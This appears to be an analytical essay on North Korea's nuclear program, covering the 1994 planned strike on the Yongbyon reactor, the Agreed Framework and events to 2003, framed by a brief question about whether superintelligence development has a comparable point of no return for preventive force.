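# North Korea's nuclear weapons, the end of military options, and whether AI has a similar point of no return

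## Nuclear thresholds and preventive force

North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006 and now has an estimated sixty warheads. In June 1994, the United States had a plan to bomb the reactor that supplied the program with plutonium, but did not carry it out. Disarming the country by force is no longer a practical policy option. The case raises the question of when it becomes too late to stop a weapons program by force. That question came up again when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which had no bomb, in 2025 and 2026. Some writers on AI policy now ask something similar about a state that tries to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

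A nuclear program becomes harder to target as it advances. It starts as a few large buildings and later consists of dozens of warheads, whose locations an attacker may not know.

### Two routes to a bomb

A nuclear bomb splits atoms in its core in a chain reaction that lasts a fraction of a second. In practice, only plutonium and highly enriched uranium, known as fissile materials, will do this.

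Some of the uranium fuel in a running reactor turns into plutonium. Operators can later dissolve the used fuel and extract the plutonium chemically, which is called reprocessing. Reactors and reprocessing plants are both large and distinctive. The former CIA analyst Froscher (2019), in *North Korea's Nuclear Program*, recounts that by April 1984 the CIA had recognized a reactor under construction at Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear site, as a future source of weapons-grade plutonium. Berry (1995), in *North Korea's Nuclear Program*, says the reactor began operating in 1986, so Washington had about two years' notice.

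International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Hans Blix, then the agency's director general, told the UN Security Council that a few kilograms of plutonium take up no more room than a fist, while every kilogram produced leaves behind about 200 cubic meters of waste (IAEA, 1993). Bombing a reactor and a reprocessing plant can stop future production, but it does not eliminate plutonium already produced, which is small enough to have been moved elsewhere before the attack.

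The other route starts from natural uranium, which is more than 99 percent uranium-238 and less than one percent uranium-235, the only one of the two that can sustain a chain reaction. A centrifuge spins uranium in gas form so that the slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts outward. Each machine separates very little, so engineers connect hundreds or thousands of them in chains to raise the share of uranium-235 step by step. Many power reactors run on fuel that is 3 to 5 percent uranium-235. The IAEA classes anything from 20 percent upward as highly enriched, and bomb designers prefer around 90 percent.

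Such a plant fits in an ordinary industrial building. In *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex*, the American nuclear scientist Hecker (2010) describes looking down that November on two halls of centrifuges, 2,000 in all according to his hosts. They said they had begun the work in April 2009. When Hecker visited the same building in February 2008, it was a workshop for reactor fuel rods. Overhead images had already revealed a new reactor pit elsewhere on the site, but the centrifuges had gone unnoticed. His hosts told him the plant made reactor fuel. He estimated that after some reconfiguration it could instead produce up to 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year. He could not confirm that it was running, and he thought its main purpose was probably civilian. He worried most that a similar plant, set up for bomb material, might exist somewhere else.

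A state may not be able to hide a centrifuge program completely. Centrifuges need special steels, ring magnets, frequency converters and vacuum equipment, and a state that cannot make these has to buy them abroad, where other governments may notice. Intelligence agencies can also mistake other sites for hidden nuclear plants. In 1998 the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, identified a large underground complex at Kumchang-ri as a copy of the plutonium works at Yongbyon. North Korea let American inspectors in the following May in return for 400,000 tons of food aid, and they found empty tunnels, with no reactor or reprocessing plant for a strike to destroy. Froscher calls the episode an embarrassment.

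The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" of nuclear material as 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 contained in highly enriched uranium. This is the approximate amount at which the agency can no longer rule out a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture, and the agency uses it to decide how often inspectors should visit. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) warns against reading it as the minimum a bomb needs, as people often do. The US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kilograms of plutonium. Moore notes that if the IAEA adopted the American figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is chronically short of money. In 2010, Hecker estimated that North Korea had 24 to 42 kilograms of plutonium, which he thought enough for four to eight primitive weapons, or five to six kilograms each. An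 estimate of North Korea's bombs based only on its plutonium can therefore double or halve depending on how much plutonium each bomb is assumed to need.

### What "crossing the threshold" can mean

Once a state has the fissile material, it has to build a working device, which for plutonium requires conventional explosives that squeeze the core evenly from all sides. It will probably want to test the device. To turn it into a usable weapon, engineers have to make it small enough for a missile to carry and sturdy enough to survive the flight. Even then, a surprise attack might destroy a handful of warheads kept at known bases. An arsenal is survivable if it is large enough, and dispersed or mobile enough, that some weapons would remain usable after such an attack.

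States do not always take these steps in order. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having tested the design. South Africa abandoned preparations for a test in 1977 under American and Soviet pressure but still built a handful of weapons. India exploded a device in 1974 but did not begin making weapons until the 1980s or early 1990s.

"Crossing the nuclear threshold" can refer to almost any point in a weapons program. Hymans (2010), in *When Does a State Become a "Nuclear Weapon State"?*, defends the oldest marker, the first test, which is public and hard to spin. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries have renounced the bomb, uses the same marker. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a device before 1967. Hymans concedes that a test can come before a country has a usable force, since India still needed at least a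 year after its 1998 tests to field even a rudimentary one. He objects that from the early 1990s officials drifted toward a lower bar, enough fissile material for one bomb. In 2004, when Mohamed ElBaradei, Blix's successor at the IAEA, was asked whether North Korea had turned its plutonium into weapons or only had weapon-grade material, he replied, "What's the difference?"

Levite and Dalton (2026), in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, treat the threshold as a zone that a state can occupy for years. They define a threshold state as one that could acquire at least one explosive device within roughly three to six months of deciding to. They put a country with a broad civilian nuclear industry and no weapons plan more than two years away. A state that has made the cores and components has passed the threshold, even if it keeps them in separate buildings, because assembly would take hours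 or days.

For a government considering an attack, fissile material deserves more weight than Hymans gives it. He asks whether a state has a working weapon, and a test is good evidence of that. An attacker also has to know whether there is still a target to hit, and there may not be one after the plutonium leaves the reprocessing plant, which can happen years before any test.

The later stages are harder to date from outside. Open Nuclear Network (2026) cautions that estimates based on fissile material may overstate how many weapons a state intends to field, since the United States produced more material than its defense required. The date also depends on the target. Hecker and Serbin, in *Hinge Points*, judge that by the end of 2017 North Korea could almost surely hit South Korea or Japan with a nuclear missile, but needed more tests before it could rely on the long-range missiles that would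 reach the United States.

### Preventive strikes, preemptive strikes and threats

A preventive strike aims to stop a rival from gaining a capability it does not yet have or cannot yet use. A preemptive strike hits a rival that the attacker believes is about to attack. The 1994 plan against the Yongbyon reactor was preventive because it aimed to keep North Korea from making more plutonium. Hecker and Serbin also call the "bloody nose" strike preventive, referring to the limited attack on nuclear sites or missiles that President Trump's advisers debated in 2017. North Korea already had bombs by then, so the label fits only if the capability in question is the ability to reach the American mainland.

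Preemption depends on signs that an attack is being prepared, such as troops moving up or crews fueling missiles, while prevention depends on a forecast of what a state will be able to build, by when, and what it will do with it. Such forecasts have a poor record. Levite and Dalton point out that even people inside a program misjudge it. Iraqi scientists, for example, promised Saddam Hussein progress that was technically out of reach. Foreign experts often reason from their own countries' experience, which may be decades old. The time needed to produce one bomb's worth of material is the easiest quantity to calculate, but it is only a partial guide to how long other governments have to respond.

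Governments also threaten to use force. Deterrence means threatening harm to keep an opponent from doing something, such as invading. Coercion means threatening or using harm to make an opponent do something it would rather not do, and coercive disarmament is coercion meant to make an opponent give up a weapon. Coercion is usually harder than deterrence because the target has to back down publicly.

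### Seoul

North Korea could deter an attack before it had a bomb. Seoul, the South Korean capital, is about 50 kilometers from the border, and North Korea keeps long-range artillery close to the demilitarized zone between the two countries. The United States stations troops in the South, so a strike on the North would expose both Seoul's residents and American forces to retaliation.

Estimates of the casualties from a North Korean artillery attack vary widely. The Nautilus Institute's *Mind the Gap Between Rhetoric and Reality* puts them at about 3,000 in the first few minutes of a barrage aimed at military targets, with the rate falling quickly as the defenders fire back, and around 30,000 in a short time if the guns fire into Seoul. The Modern War Institute's *Why North Korea’s Artillery Threat Should Not Be Exaggerated* gives a range of about 4,500 to more than 200,000, depending partly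 on the scale of the attack. The toll also depends heavily on how quickly South Korean and American forces could stop the guns. According to NBC Philadelphia's *Missiles aren’t the only threat from North Korea*, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, judged in 2020 that these forces would struggle to do serious damage to the artillery, because it can shelter underground.

More recently, *Lost Seoul?* (Anderson and Press 2025) tests the common belief that the artillery could destroy the city. According to a notice from Anderson's university (Elliott School 2025), the study finds that South Korea's modernized forces and civil defense preparations have greatly reduced the threat. That finding is about the present balance and is a weak guide to 1994, when North Korea was starting to give priority to guns that could reach the capital and South Korea had not yet built the military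 that Anderson and Press describe. Decisions then depended on what officials expected to happen to Seoul, and they had no such study to reassure them.

### Inspectors, and the program to 1993

The NPT does not forbid reactors, enrichment or reprocessing. A member without nuclear weapons must place all its nuclear material under IAEA safeguards, a system of declarations, measurements and inspections, and it may leave the treaty after 90 days' notice. The inspectors' remit covers only nuclear material, and Levite and Dalton observe that no international body has a standing mandate to look into warhead design or missiles. Inspectors can still learn a good deal about plutonium they never see. Waste carries an isotopic signature of the fuel it came from, so if a sample matches none of the plutonium a state has declared, the declaration is incomplete. Blix compared North Korea's plutonium and waste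 to two gloves that do not make a pair.

North Korea began building the Yongbyon reactor in 1980. It joined the NPT in December 1985, after the United States pressed the Soviet Union to make membership a condition of selling it power reactors. It then delayed its safeguards agreement for more than six years, partly because the IAEA had sent it the wrong documents. In 1989 it shut the reactor down for a few weeks, and American officials later suspected that it had used the pause to obtain plutonium. Relations improved in late 1991, when the United States withdrew its nuclear weapons from the South and the two Koreas jointly renounced nuclear weapons, reprocessing and enrichment. Inspections started in May 1992. North Korea declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium in a single run in 1990, but the IAEA's samples suggested several runs. The agency asked to examine two sites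 that looked like nuclear waste stores. Satellite pictures showed that one had been covered with fresh earth, trees and shrubs. North Korea said both sites were military and refused access. On March 12, 1993, it gave notice that it would leave the NPT, which no member had done before, but it suspended the withdrawal that June.

Blix told the Security Council that his analysts could not say whether the undeclared plutonium came to "grams or kilograms". A bomb takes several kilograms. In November 1993 American intelligence agencies judged the odds "better than even" that North Korea had already produced one or two weapons. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented, and three officials who worked on the crisis later dismissed the estimate as "precision without accuracy". Hymans thinks the estimate was wrong, because the device that North Korea tested in 2006 probably yielded less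 than a kiloton, and a country that could not make a proper bomb in 2006 is unlikely to have had one in 1993. That is a good argument that North Korea had no weapon in 1993, but it does not settle how much undeclared plutonium the country had. If there were a few kilograms, an air strike on Yongbyon might well have missed them.

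## June 1994: the planned strike on the Yongbyon reactor

Late in 1991, more than two years before the Pentagon planned to bomb Yongbyon, the first President Bush's defense secretary, Dick Cheney, visited Seoul. Berry recounts that Cheney called a North Korea armed with nuclear weapons and missiles the most serious threat to peace in East Asia. But he also told South Korean and Japanese leaders not to consider "military measures", because discussing them could jeopardize diplomacy that had barely started. His advice appears in a State Department planning paper from that December, which Wampler (2017) published with other declassified files in *Engaging North Korea*. Wampler concludes that the administration took military action off the table. In the paper, however, Cheney objects only to the timing and gives no view on whether an attack could succeed. By the spring of 1994 the diplomacy had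 nearly collapsed.

### The fuel rods

After North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the NPT in June 1993, it claimed a "unique status", partly in the treaty and partly out. It would let inspectors confirm that nobody was diverting fuel at Yongbyon, but not investigate its earlier reprocessing until it had a settlement with the United States. The IAEA wanted full access because it had missed Iraq's bomb program before the 1991 Gulf War and did not want to set a lenient precedent. Sigal argues in *The North Korean Nuclear Crisis* that Washington made matters worse by letting the agency decide when talks could go ahead.

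In December 1993 the United States and North Korea agreed on four steps, which they later scheduled for March 1, 1994. Inspections would start, the United States and South Korea would suspend their large annual exercise, Team Spirit, the two Koreas would resume working-level contacts, and Washington would schedule a new round of high-level talks. The deal lasted about two weeks. South Korea refused to call off the exercise until the North had exchanged envoys with it, which went beyond the agreed text. North Korea then stopped the inspectors from taking swabs in the reprocessing plant, which it had agreed to allow in February. The swabs would have shown whether anyone had handled spent fuel there since the last visit. The IAEA withdrew its team on March 15, and Washington canceled the talks the next day.

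On May 12, North Korea told the agency that it had begun to unload the reactor. Berry puts the number of fuel rods at about 8,000 and Sigal at 7,500. The rods held enough plutonium for five or six bombs.

The rods could also show whether North Korea had removed fuel before. The longer a rod stays in a running reactor, the more of its uranium the chain reaction uses up, and scientists can measure this "burn-up" afterwards. If some rods had spent less time in the reactor than the rest, inspectors would know that operators had replaced the originals, probably during the 1989 shutdown, and could work out how much plutonium North Korea might have taken from them. The IAEA therefore wanted to set aside 300 rods and to know which channel of the reactor each had come from. North Korea refused. The CIA had expected the unloading to take three months and the IAEA six, which seemed to leave time to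 negotiate. But on June 2, three weeks after the notice, the IAEA announced that it was too late to select the rods it needed. An American technical team thought it could still reconstruct the reactor's history, either from a larger sample or from 21 damaged rods that North Korea had removed earlier.

The unloading damaged the evidence about old plutonium but did not yet give North Korea any new plutonium for bombs. Inspectors watched the rods go into nearby cooling ponds. North Korea still had to reprocess them, which it could have done within months.

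Perry and his assistant secretary, Ashton Carter, later described this moment as more alarming than it was. In a 2002 newspaper commentary, summarized in Dawn's *Clinton almost attacked N.Korea* (2002), they wrote that North Korea had ejected the inspectors. Perry repeated this in a PBS interview, Frontline's *William Perry* (2003), and called the expulsion the crucial action of the crisis. The Pentagon's papers contradict him. A declassified file that opens with the US Department of Defense's *Discussion Paper for SSK, 5 May 1994* (1994) includes a June 6 note about two replacement inspectors cleared to travel to Yongbyon. On June 13 North Korea said it would no longer allow inspections, but it did not follow through. As long as the inspectors stayed, Washington would probably have had some warning before reprocessing began.

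### Sanctions and reinforcements

The administration's public response was economic pressure. On June 3 Clinton told Russian president Boris Yeltsin that the United States was pursuing sanctions at the UN, according to the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on the President's Telephone Conversations* (1994). The draft resolution, as Berry describes it, gave North Korea a month to restore relations with the IAEA. After that, it would ban arms exports to the country and end economic, technical and cultural assistance. Harsher economic measures would come later, mostly because China disliked even mild measures and could veto a resolution. Washington sounded out Japan and South Korea about acting without the UN. Both would accept a first phase of sanctions, but neither was eager to act without the Security Council.

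North Korea said it would treat UN sanctions as a declaration of war. Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, had heard this in person from the head of the North Korean delegation. Because the UN had fought in the Korean War, which ended only in an armistice, North Korea could present a UN embargo as a breach of that armistice. Gallucci told Jamie McIntyre, a former CNN Pentagon correspondent who wrote about the crisis for The Daily Beast, that he found this plausible.

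Perry took the threat seriously enough to advise Clinton to reinforce the about 37,000 American troops in South Korea before any sanctions passed. The Pentagon favored the middle of the three options he prepared, which would send 10,000 more troops, F-117 stealth aircraft, long-range bombers and another aircraft carrier group, while some American civilians left Seoul. Perry thought well-prepared forces would suffer far fewer casualties if North Korea invaded.

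The reinforcements could themselves have started a war. American analysts believed that North Korea's main lesson from the Gulf War was never to give the United States time to build up its forces. If North Korea's leaders saw troops landing and families leaving, they might have decided to attack first. Gallucci compared the danger to 1914, when precautions on each side brought the other closer to war. In Seoul the stock market fell and shoppers cleared the shelves. According to a Pentagon note of June 23, an estimated 83,000 people might need evacuating, most of them from Seoul, and Kim Il Sung, North Korea's leader, had criticized his military suppliers that week for failing to prepare for war.

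### The strike plan

Perry also ordered a plan to destroy Yongbyon from the air. Ashton Carter describes it most fully in Frontline's *Ashton Carter* and his Harvard Magazine article *The Korean Nuclear Crisis*, both from 2003. Planners studied each building at the site, including the reactor, the fuel fabrication plant, the reprocessing plant and new reactor construction, and worked out where a precision weapon would have to land to destroy it. Fighters, heavy bombers or cruise missiles could deliver the weapons. McIntyre describes a combination of cruise missiles and F-117s, ready at a few days' notice and with little risk to American crews.

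Bombing the reactor risked spreading radioactive material because its core contained graphite, which can burn. At Chernobyl in 1986, a fire in a much larger graphite reactor carried radioactive material across Europe. Ashton Carter says the planners were very confident that they could collapse the Yongbyon reactor onto its fuel and entomb the plutonium without sending a radioactive plume downwind, even if the reactor was running. He expected the strike to set the program back "many years". Perry also said there was "no question that it could be done". Both men give their own judgment without the analysis behind it, so readers can't check the claim about radiation from their accounts.

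Ashton Carter's description of plutonium inside a reactor also fits early May better than mid-June. By June 16, when Clinton met his advisers to choose among the reinforcement options, the fuel had gone to the cooling ponds or was on its way there. Bombing the reactor then would have prevented it from making more plutonium, but the five or six bombs' worth it had already made was elsewhere on the site. Two former Bush administration officials, Brent Scowcroft and Arnold Kanter, had noticed this. In a Washington Post article of June 15, they proposed an ultimatum that North Korea accept continuous monitoring or the United States would remove its ability to reprocess by bombing the reprocessing plant and the fuel in the ponds. They accepted that this might start a second Korean war. Carter probably thought a strike could bury stored fuel too, since he worried in 2003 that North Korea might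 truck the rods away before anyone could entomb them.

Almost everything the public knows about the plan comes from the officials who made it. Most of the Pentagon file is blacked out. Its readable parts and Perry's June 17 statement to the Senate Armed Services Committee cover sanctions, talks and reinforcements, but contain no strike option. The officials' accounts are still good evidence that a plan existed, because Perry and Ashton Carter described it in similar terms in 1999, 2002 and 2003. They are weaker evidence of how close Clinton came to using it.

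### What the casualty figures count

The strike itself would have killed relatively few people. The large numbers people quote about 1994 are for the war that might have followed, and they do not all measure the same thing.

The most precise estimate is that 52,000 American service members would be killed or wounded in the first 90 days of a full-scale war. Military leaders gave Clinton this figure in May 1994, according to *The Two Koreas* (1997), a history by the former Washington Post correspondent Don Oberdorfer. Oberdorfer also reports an estimate of 490,000 South Korean military casualties, which gets much less attention. Neither number includes civilians or North Koreans.

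The estimate of up to a million deaths also comes from Oberdorfer, who attributes it to General Gary Luck, the commander of American forces in Korea. It includes 80,000 to 100,000 Americans. McIntyre writes that Pentagon war games predicted at least a million dead and wounded, military and civilian, on both sides, but he names no document.

In the Harvard Magazine article, Ashton Carter wrote that a war in the crowded suburbs of Seoul could cause "hundreds of thousands" of casualties, counting American, South Korean and North Korean soldiers and civilians. He spoke to Frontline of "many, many tens of thousands of deaths". The two statements are compatible if the larger figure includes the wounded. "Hundreds of thousands" also appears in Perry and Carter's 2002 commentary, but there it refers to the American troops they planned to mobilize, not to casualties.

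All of these estimates are for the case in which North Korea answered a strike with all-out war. Perry told Frontline that the planners thought a strike was quite likely to trigger some military action and "possibly even an invasion of South Korea". Nobody in these accounts gives a probability of all-out war, and without one a president could not work out from the estimates how many deaths to expect from ordering the strike. Ashton Carter believed that the United States could make such a war less likely by warning North Korea that an attack on the South would end its regime, but he admitted that nobody could assure Clinton the warning would work.

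South Korean officials were much less interested in the odds. On April 21, 1994, Perry met the defense minister, Rhee Byong Tae, in Seoul. The National Security Archive (2014), a research group, published the declassified embassy cable about the meeting. "If there is another war, the country will be totally wiped out," Rhee said. He recalled two million casualties in the Korean War and predicted that a new war would be a hundred times worse. That would be 200 million casualties, several times the peninsula's population, so the figure is not a usable estimate, but it shows how much South Korea thought it stood to lose. Perry answered, "We will not initiate war." He added that the allies should not provoke one either, or invite one by being weak.

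That promise is hard to reconcile with a plan to bomb North Korea. Perry later explained that the administration was willing to risk war but not to start one. Ashton Carter said more bluntly that after the strike, the ball would be in North Korea's court. On that view, the United States would be responsible for bombing Yongbyon and North Korea for whatever came next. People in Seoul would have been under fire whichever government was to blame, so Rhee had little reason to care about the distinction.

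### June 16

Clinton met his national security team in the White House on June 16. Perry and General John Shalikashvili, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, presented the three reinforcement options. Perry recalls that they were still explaining them when Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang. Gallucci remembers that someone came in to tell him Carter wanted to speak to him, and that Clinton had not yet chosen an option. Sigal writes that Clinton decided that day to send substantial reinforcements. The Pentagon file does not show which account is right. A memorandum prepared for the meeting has attachments on military readiness, the sanctions draft and North Korea's departure from the IAEA, but its list of topics is blacked out. Perry and Gallucci were both in the room and agree with each other, so their version is more likely.

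When Carter called, Clinton was choosing how many troops to send to defend South Korea. Accounts that say he was about to order the bombing are wrong. Perry told McIntyre in 1999 that he had left the strike out of that day's briefing. "I concluded that was too likely to start a war," he said. He and his commanders had discussed the plan only two days earlier, and he kept it in reserve in case sanctions failed. In 2003 he told Frontline that the administration had never rejected the plan and had only "set it off to the side" while it pursued the alternatives.

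### Jimmy Carter in Pyongyang

Jimmy Carter had held an invitation to Pyongyang since 1991. He went as a private citizen with no authority to negotiate, although Gallucci and other administration officials briefed him first. Officials told reporters that he was traveling on his own initiative, which allowed the White House to disown him if the trip went badly.

On June 16 Kim Il Sung told Carter that North Korea would freeze its nuclear program and let the inspectors stay in exchange for light-water reactors, a common type of power reactor that is less convenient for making bomb-grade plutonium. Carter described the offer on CNN and called the sanctions campaign "a serious mistake". Sigal writes that support for sanctions in the Security Council then disappeared.

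Much of Kim's offer was old. North Korean officials had asked for light-water reactors in May 1992, offering to give up reprocessing in return, but the Bush administration had not replied. In July 1993 the United States had said it would support the idea in principle. Berry notes that shortly before Carter's trip, Kim had told a visiting American specialist that he would freeze plutonium extraction if the United States firmly committed to helping with new reactors. Carter's contribution was to get the promise from Kim in person and announce it on television before officials in Washington could criticize its details.

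Clinton's officials were cautious at first. A Pentagon summary of June 17 describes Gallucci as wary of Carter's mission, and Perry told the Senate that day that North Korea's offer could be promising if the freeze was genuine and verifiable. Consultations on sanctions continued. On June 22, according to the White House's *Remarks and an Exchange With Reporters on North Korea* (1994), Clinton said he had formal confirmation that North Korea would not refuel the reactor or reprocess the spent fuel while talks continued, and that the IAEA would keep its inspectors and equipment at Yongbyon. Critics thought he had given up his leverage. The Heritage Foundation's *Fixing Jimmy Carter's Mistakes* blamed the visit for Clinton's decision to suspend the threat of sanctions.

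### The Agreed Framework

Kim Il Sung died in July, but the negotiators still reached a deal on October 21, 1994. Under the Agreed Framework, as Perry describes it, North Korea would suspend all activity at Yongbyon, and IAEA inspectors and remote equipment would monitor the site continuously. The United States, Japan and South Korea would provide two light-water reactors under safeguards. Until those were running, the allies would supply heavy fuel oil to make up for the lost electricity. When construction of the reactors reached a specified stage, North Korea would dismantle its facilities at Yongbyon. Both sides also agreed to work toward normal relations.

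South Korea agreed to pay most of the cost of the reactors. Its share was around $3 billion, according to a State Department memorandum of November 1994. The United States paid for much of the oil, and Perry took the first $10 million or $15 million from the Pentagon's emergency funds because the State Department had no money for it. Many senators resented that the deal was not a treaty, which would have given them a vote. Perry thought their hostility made the promised diplomatic relations impossible.

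The freeze held for eight years. Ashton Carter estimated in 2003 that without it, North Korea could have had enough plutonium for about 50 bombs. The freeze also stopped work on two larger reactors and a second reprocessing line, which Sigal says would have allowed up to 30 more bombs a year. The production it prevented matters more than the spent fuel in the ponds, which held enough plutonium for five or six bombs.

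The deal had gaps that a strike would not have closed either. It did not cover missiles or provide regular checks for a weapons laboratory or a uranium plant elsewhere in the country, and North Korea began a secret uranium program while the freeze was in force. North Korea would have to hand over any plutonium from 1989 only in later phases, which the parties never reached. One weakness particular to the deal was that the spent fuel stayed at Yongbyon. Gallucci had pressed for it to leave North Korea as soon as possible. An American team helped pack the rods into canisters, but North Korea could return to them if the agreement failed, as it did after 2002.

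### Why Clinton never ordered the strike

Kim Young-sam, South Korea's president at the time, said that he had prevented the strike. The Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 24 May 2000* (2000) summarizes a newspaper interview from that year in which he said a last-minute telephone call had stopped Clinton from launching an air strike. In Fox News' *Clinton and Former South Korean President Argued Over Attacking North*, he says that Clinton was determined to bomb at once and had an aircraft carrier and seven other warships moving up the coast. He also says he told Clinton that no South Korean troops would support the attack. Na's *US Planned Attack on Yongbyon in 1994* (2009) reports that in 2009 he spoke of two carriers and 33 destroyers waiting for the order.

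Kim Young-sam's story is hard to accept as he tells it. The size of the fleet varies from one account to another, and the largest version does not fit the reinforcement plan, in which a further carrier group was still only an option on June 16. Perry says he had not presented the strike to Clinton that day. Public records include two calls between Clinton and Kim that month. On June 3 they discussed North Korea while Kim was in Moscow, and on June 22, according to the White House's *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation* (1994), Clinton called to go over the day's events after the freeze. Neither record shows whether they argued about bombing between those dates. Kim may well have objected strongly, but the evidence that he stopped an attack already in motion comes mostly from him.

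South Korean opposition could have mattered even without a dramatic call. American troops in South Korea would have fought beside South Korean ones, and Rhee's warning in April had made Seoul's opposition to a war clear. But the South Korean government was not conciliatory. Its demands had twice held up talks between Washington and Pyongyang that winter.

Perry's explanation, that a strike was too likely to start a war, is the best supported. He gave it in 1999 and 2003, and the cable from April confirms that he and his ally were worried about war at the time. But it is incomplete, because Ashton Carter had helped prepare the same plan, expected the same horrific war if things went wrong, and thought the risk worth running. He regarded a nuclear North Korea as the greater danger. The two men differed over how much risk of war they would accept to prevent that, and Perry was the one who briefed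 the president.

The administration planned to send reinforcements, then impose sanctions, then consider force if sanctions failed, which gave Perry a reason to wait. It had not finished reinforcing when Jimmy Carter called. His visit ended the sanctions campaign, whose failure might have forced Clinton to decide whether to strike Yongbyon. The visit also interrupted a more immediate danger than a strike, since the reinforcements alone might have led North Korea to attack.

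Perry insists that the plan was not a bluff. "We have said that many times since then, but then we really meant it," he said of the American vow not to permit a North Korean bomb, according to the Philippine Star (2017). He also believes that the threat of force helped to produce the freeze. Sigal concludes nearly the opposite, that coercion failed for three years before cooperation succeeded in four months. North Korea had offered similar terms before the threats peaked, and it had left the fuel in the reactor for more than a year after the IAEA expected it to unload, which supports Sigal's view. But it did eventually unload the reactor, and Kim made his promise to Carter in the same week that Washington was preparing sanctions and reinforcements, so the timing fits either view. Perry conceded that Washington was only guessing at North Korea's intentions.

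### The plutonium a strike would have missed

If Clinton had ordered the strike and the bombs had hit their targets, North Korea would have lost its working reactor, its reprocessing plant and an unfinished reactor about ten times as powerful. Berry places a still larger unfinished reactor at Taechon, a separate site, so a strike on Yongbyon alone would not have destroyed it. If the bombs had also buried the fuel in the ponds, North Korea would have lost material for another five or six weapons. Rebuilding would have taken years, and satellites could have monitored it. If no war had followed, the strike would have been a success for a government that wanted to keep North Korea from building dozens of bombs.

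A strike on Yongbyon would not have met the standard of success Perry described, no North Korean bomb at all, because planners could not have targeted the plutonium that North Korea might already have extracted. In December 1993, according to Berry, The New York Times reported an intelligence estimate that North Korea might have extracted as much as 26 pounds of plutonium from fuel it removed in 1989. That is about 12 kilograms, one and a half times the IAEA's significant quantity and three times the American one. Ashton Carter accepted that the amount was unknown and could be enough for one or two bombs. "No one outside North Korea now knows where that plutonium is," he wrote in 2003. He called it a "starter kit" toward an arsenal.

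The estimate might have been wrong. Gallucci spoke of "eight or two or no kilograms" from the past, and thought it absurd to chase them while North Korea went on to accumulate hundreds. By late 1993 the administration largely agreed with him and had put stopping future production ahead of investigating the past. A strike would have suited that priority, but it would have made it harder to find out how much plutonium North Korea had already produced. The plan was to bury the spent rods, the best remaining evidence of what happened in 1989, under rubble. The inspectors would presumably have had to leave. North Korea would have kept whatever plutonium it had hidden and had a stronger motive to turn it into a weapon.

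The hidden plutonium also made retaliation harder to predict. In a speech on June 10, 1994, Ashton Carter said the Pentagon was studying scenarios in which North Korea might use nuclear and other forces if the confrontation led to war. Perry wrote in 1999 of a war that might involve weapons of mass destruction. If Hymans is right that North Korea had no working bomb in 1994, it could not have used nuclear weapons, but Carter and Perry had no way to be sure of that.

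To hit all the plutonium, the United States would have had to bomb Yongbyon before North Korea first reprocessed its fuel, in 1989 according to the IAEA's samples. American intelligence did not know about the reprocessing then. It found out in May 1992 from North Korea's declaration to the IAEA. Analysts concluded only afterwards that there might be enough plutonium for one or two bombs, and by then it could have been anywhere in the country.

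## 2002 to 2006: the plutonium is extracted and a bomb is tested

For eight years after the Agreed Framework, the spent fuel from the Yongbyon reactor sat in a pond at the site, where inspectors could monitor it and American aircraft could have hit it. North Korea removed the fuel in the first half of 2003, while the United States was invading Iraq. Its scientists almost certainly extracted the plutonium, which gave the country enough to use some in a nuclear test in October 2006.

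### The uranium accusation

By 2002 both governments were dissatisfied with the Agreed Framework. *The United States, North Korea, and the End of the Agreed Framework* (Pollack, 2003) describes North Korea's complaint that the promised light-water reactors were far behind schedule, and Washington's that the North had still not explained its earlier nuclear work. As late as 2001, senior American officials acknowledged that North Korea was keeping its side of the deal. But the Bush administration was divided over what to do next. According to the Arms Control Association, some officials thought North Korea might trade away important military capabilities if offered enough in return, while others wanted to leave the agreement and work toward regime change. In March 2001 Secretary of State Colin Powell said the administration was ready to resume Clinton's missile talks, and Bush contradicted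 him the next day.

In the summer of 2002 the CIA concluded that North Korea had a secret uranium enrichment program, which had probably begun in the late 1990s. Its analysts cited large purchases of material for a centrifuge plant. In November they judged that the plant was at least three years from operating and could eventually produce enough uranium for two or more bombs a year.

James Kelly, an assistant secretary of state, flew to Pyongyang in early October to confront the North Koreans. Pollack writes that Kelly gave them no detailed evidence and that they at first denied the accusation. At the final meeting Kang Sok Ju, the first vice foreign minister, reportedly admitted to a secret weapons program and claimed a right to "more powerful things as well". North Korea later disputed the American account. In January 2004 another vice minister, Kim Gye Gwan, told visiting Americans that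 North Korea had no highly enriched uranium program. "We chose the plutonium path," he said, according to slides about the visit on the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies website (2022). The centrifuges Hecker saw in 2010 make Kim's denial hard to believe, but they don't show how far the work had got by 2002.

On November 14, 2002, the international consortium that was building the light-water reactors suspended the oil deliveries, starting with the December shipment. The suspension mattered more to a would-be attacker than the uranium program did, because North Korea was keeping the fuel rods in the pond partly in exchange for the oil. The centrifuge plant was unfinished and could have been in any industrial building, so the uranium program offered little to bomb. Ashton Carter told Frontline in March 2003 that the plutonium could produce five or six bombs within a few weeks,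 while the uranium would produce none for many months.

Hecker and Serbin argue that Washington repeatedly made political decisions about North Korea without working out the technical consequences. The oil cut-off fits that charge well. The administration gave up its hold on material that was nearly ready to punish work on material that was years away. The administration's supporters thought the deal had been wrong from the start. Richard Perle, a Pentagon adviser, said in the film *Kim's Nuclear Gamble* (2003) that paying blackmail only invites more of it. North Korea, for its part, could have restarted the reactor for electricity and left the old rods alone. Hecker and Serbin also fault Pyongyang for sometimes speeding up its weapons work before diplomacy had time to succeed.

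### The inspectors leave

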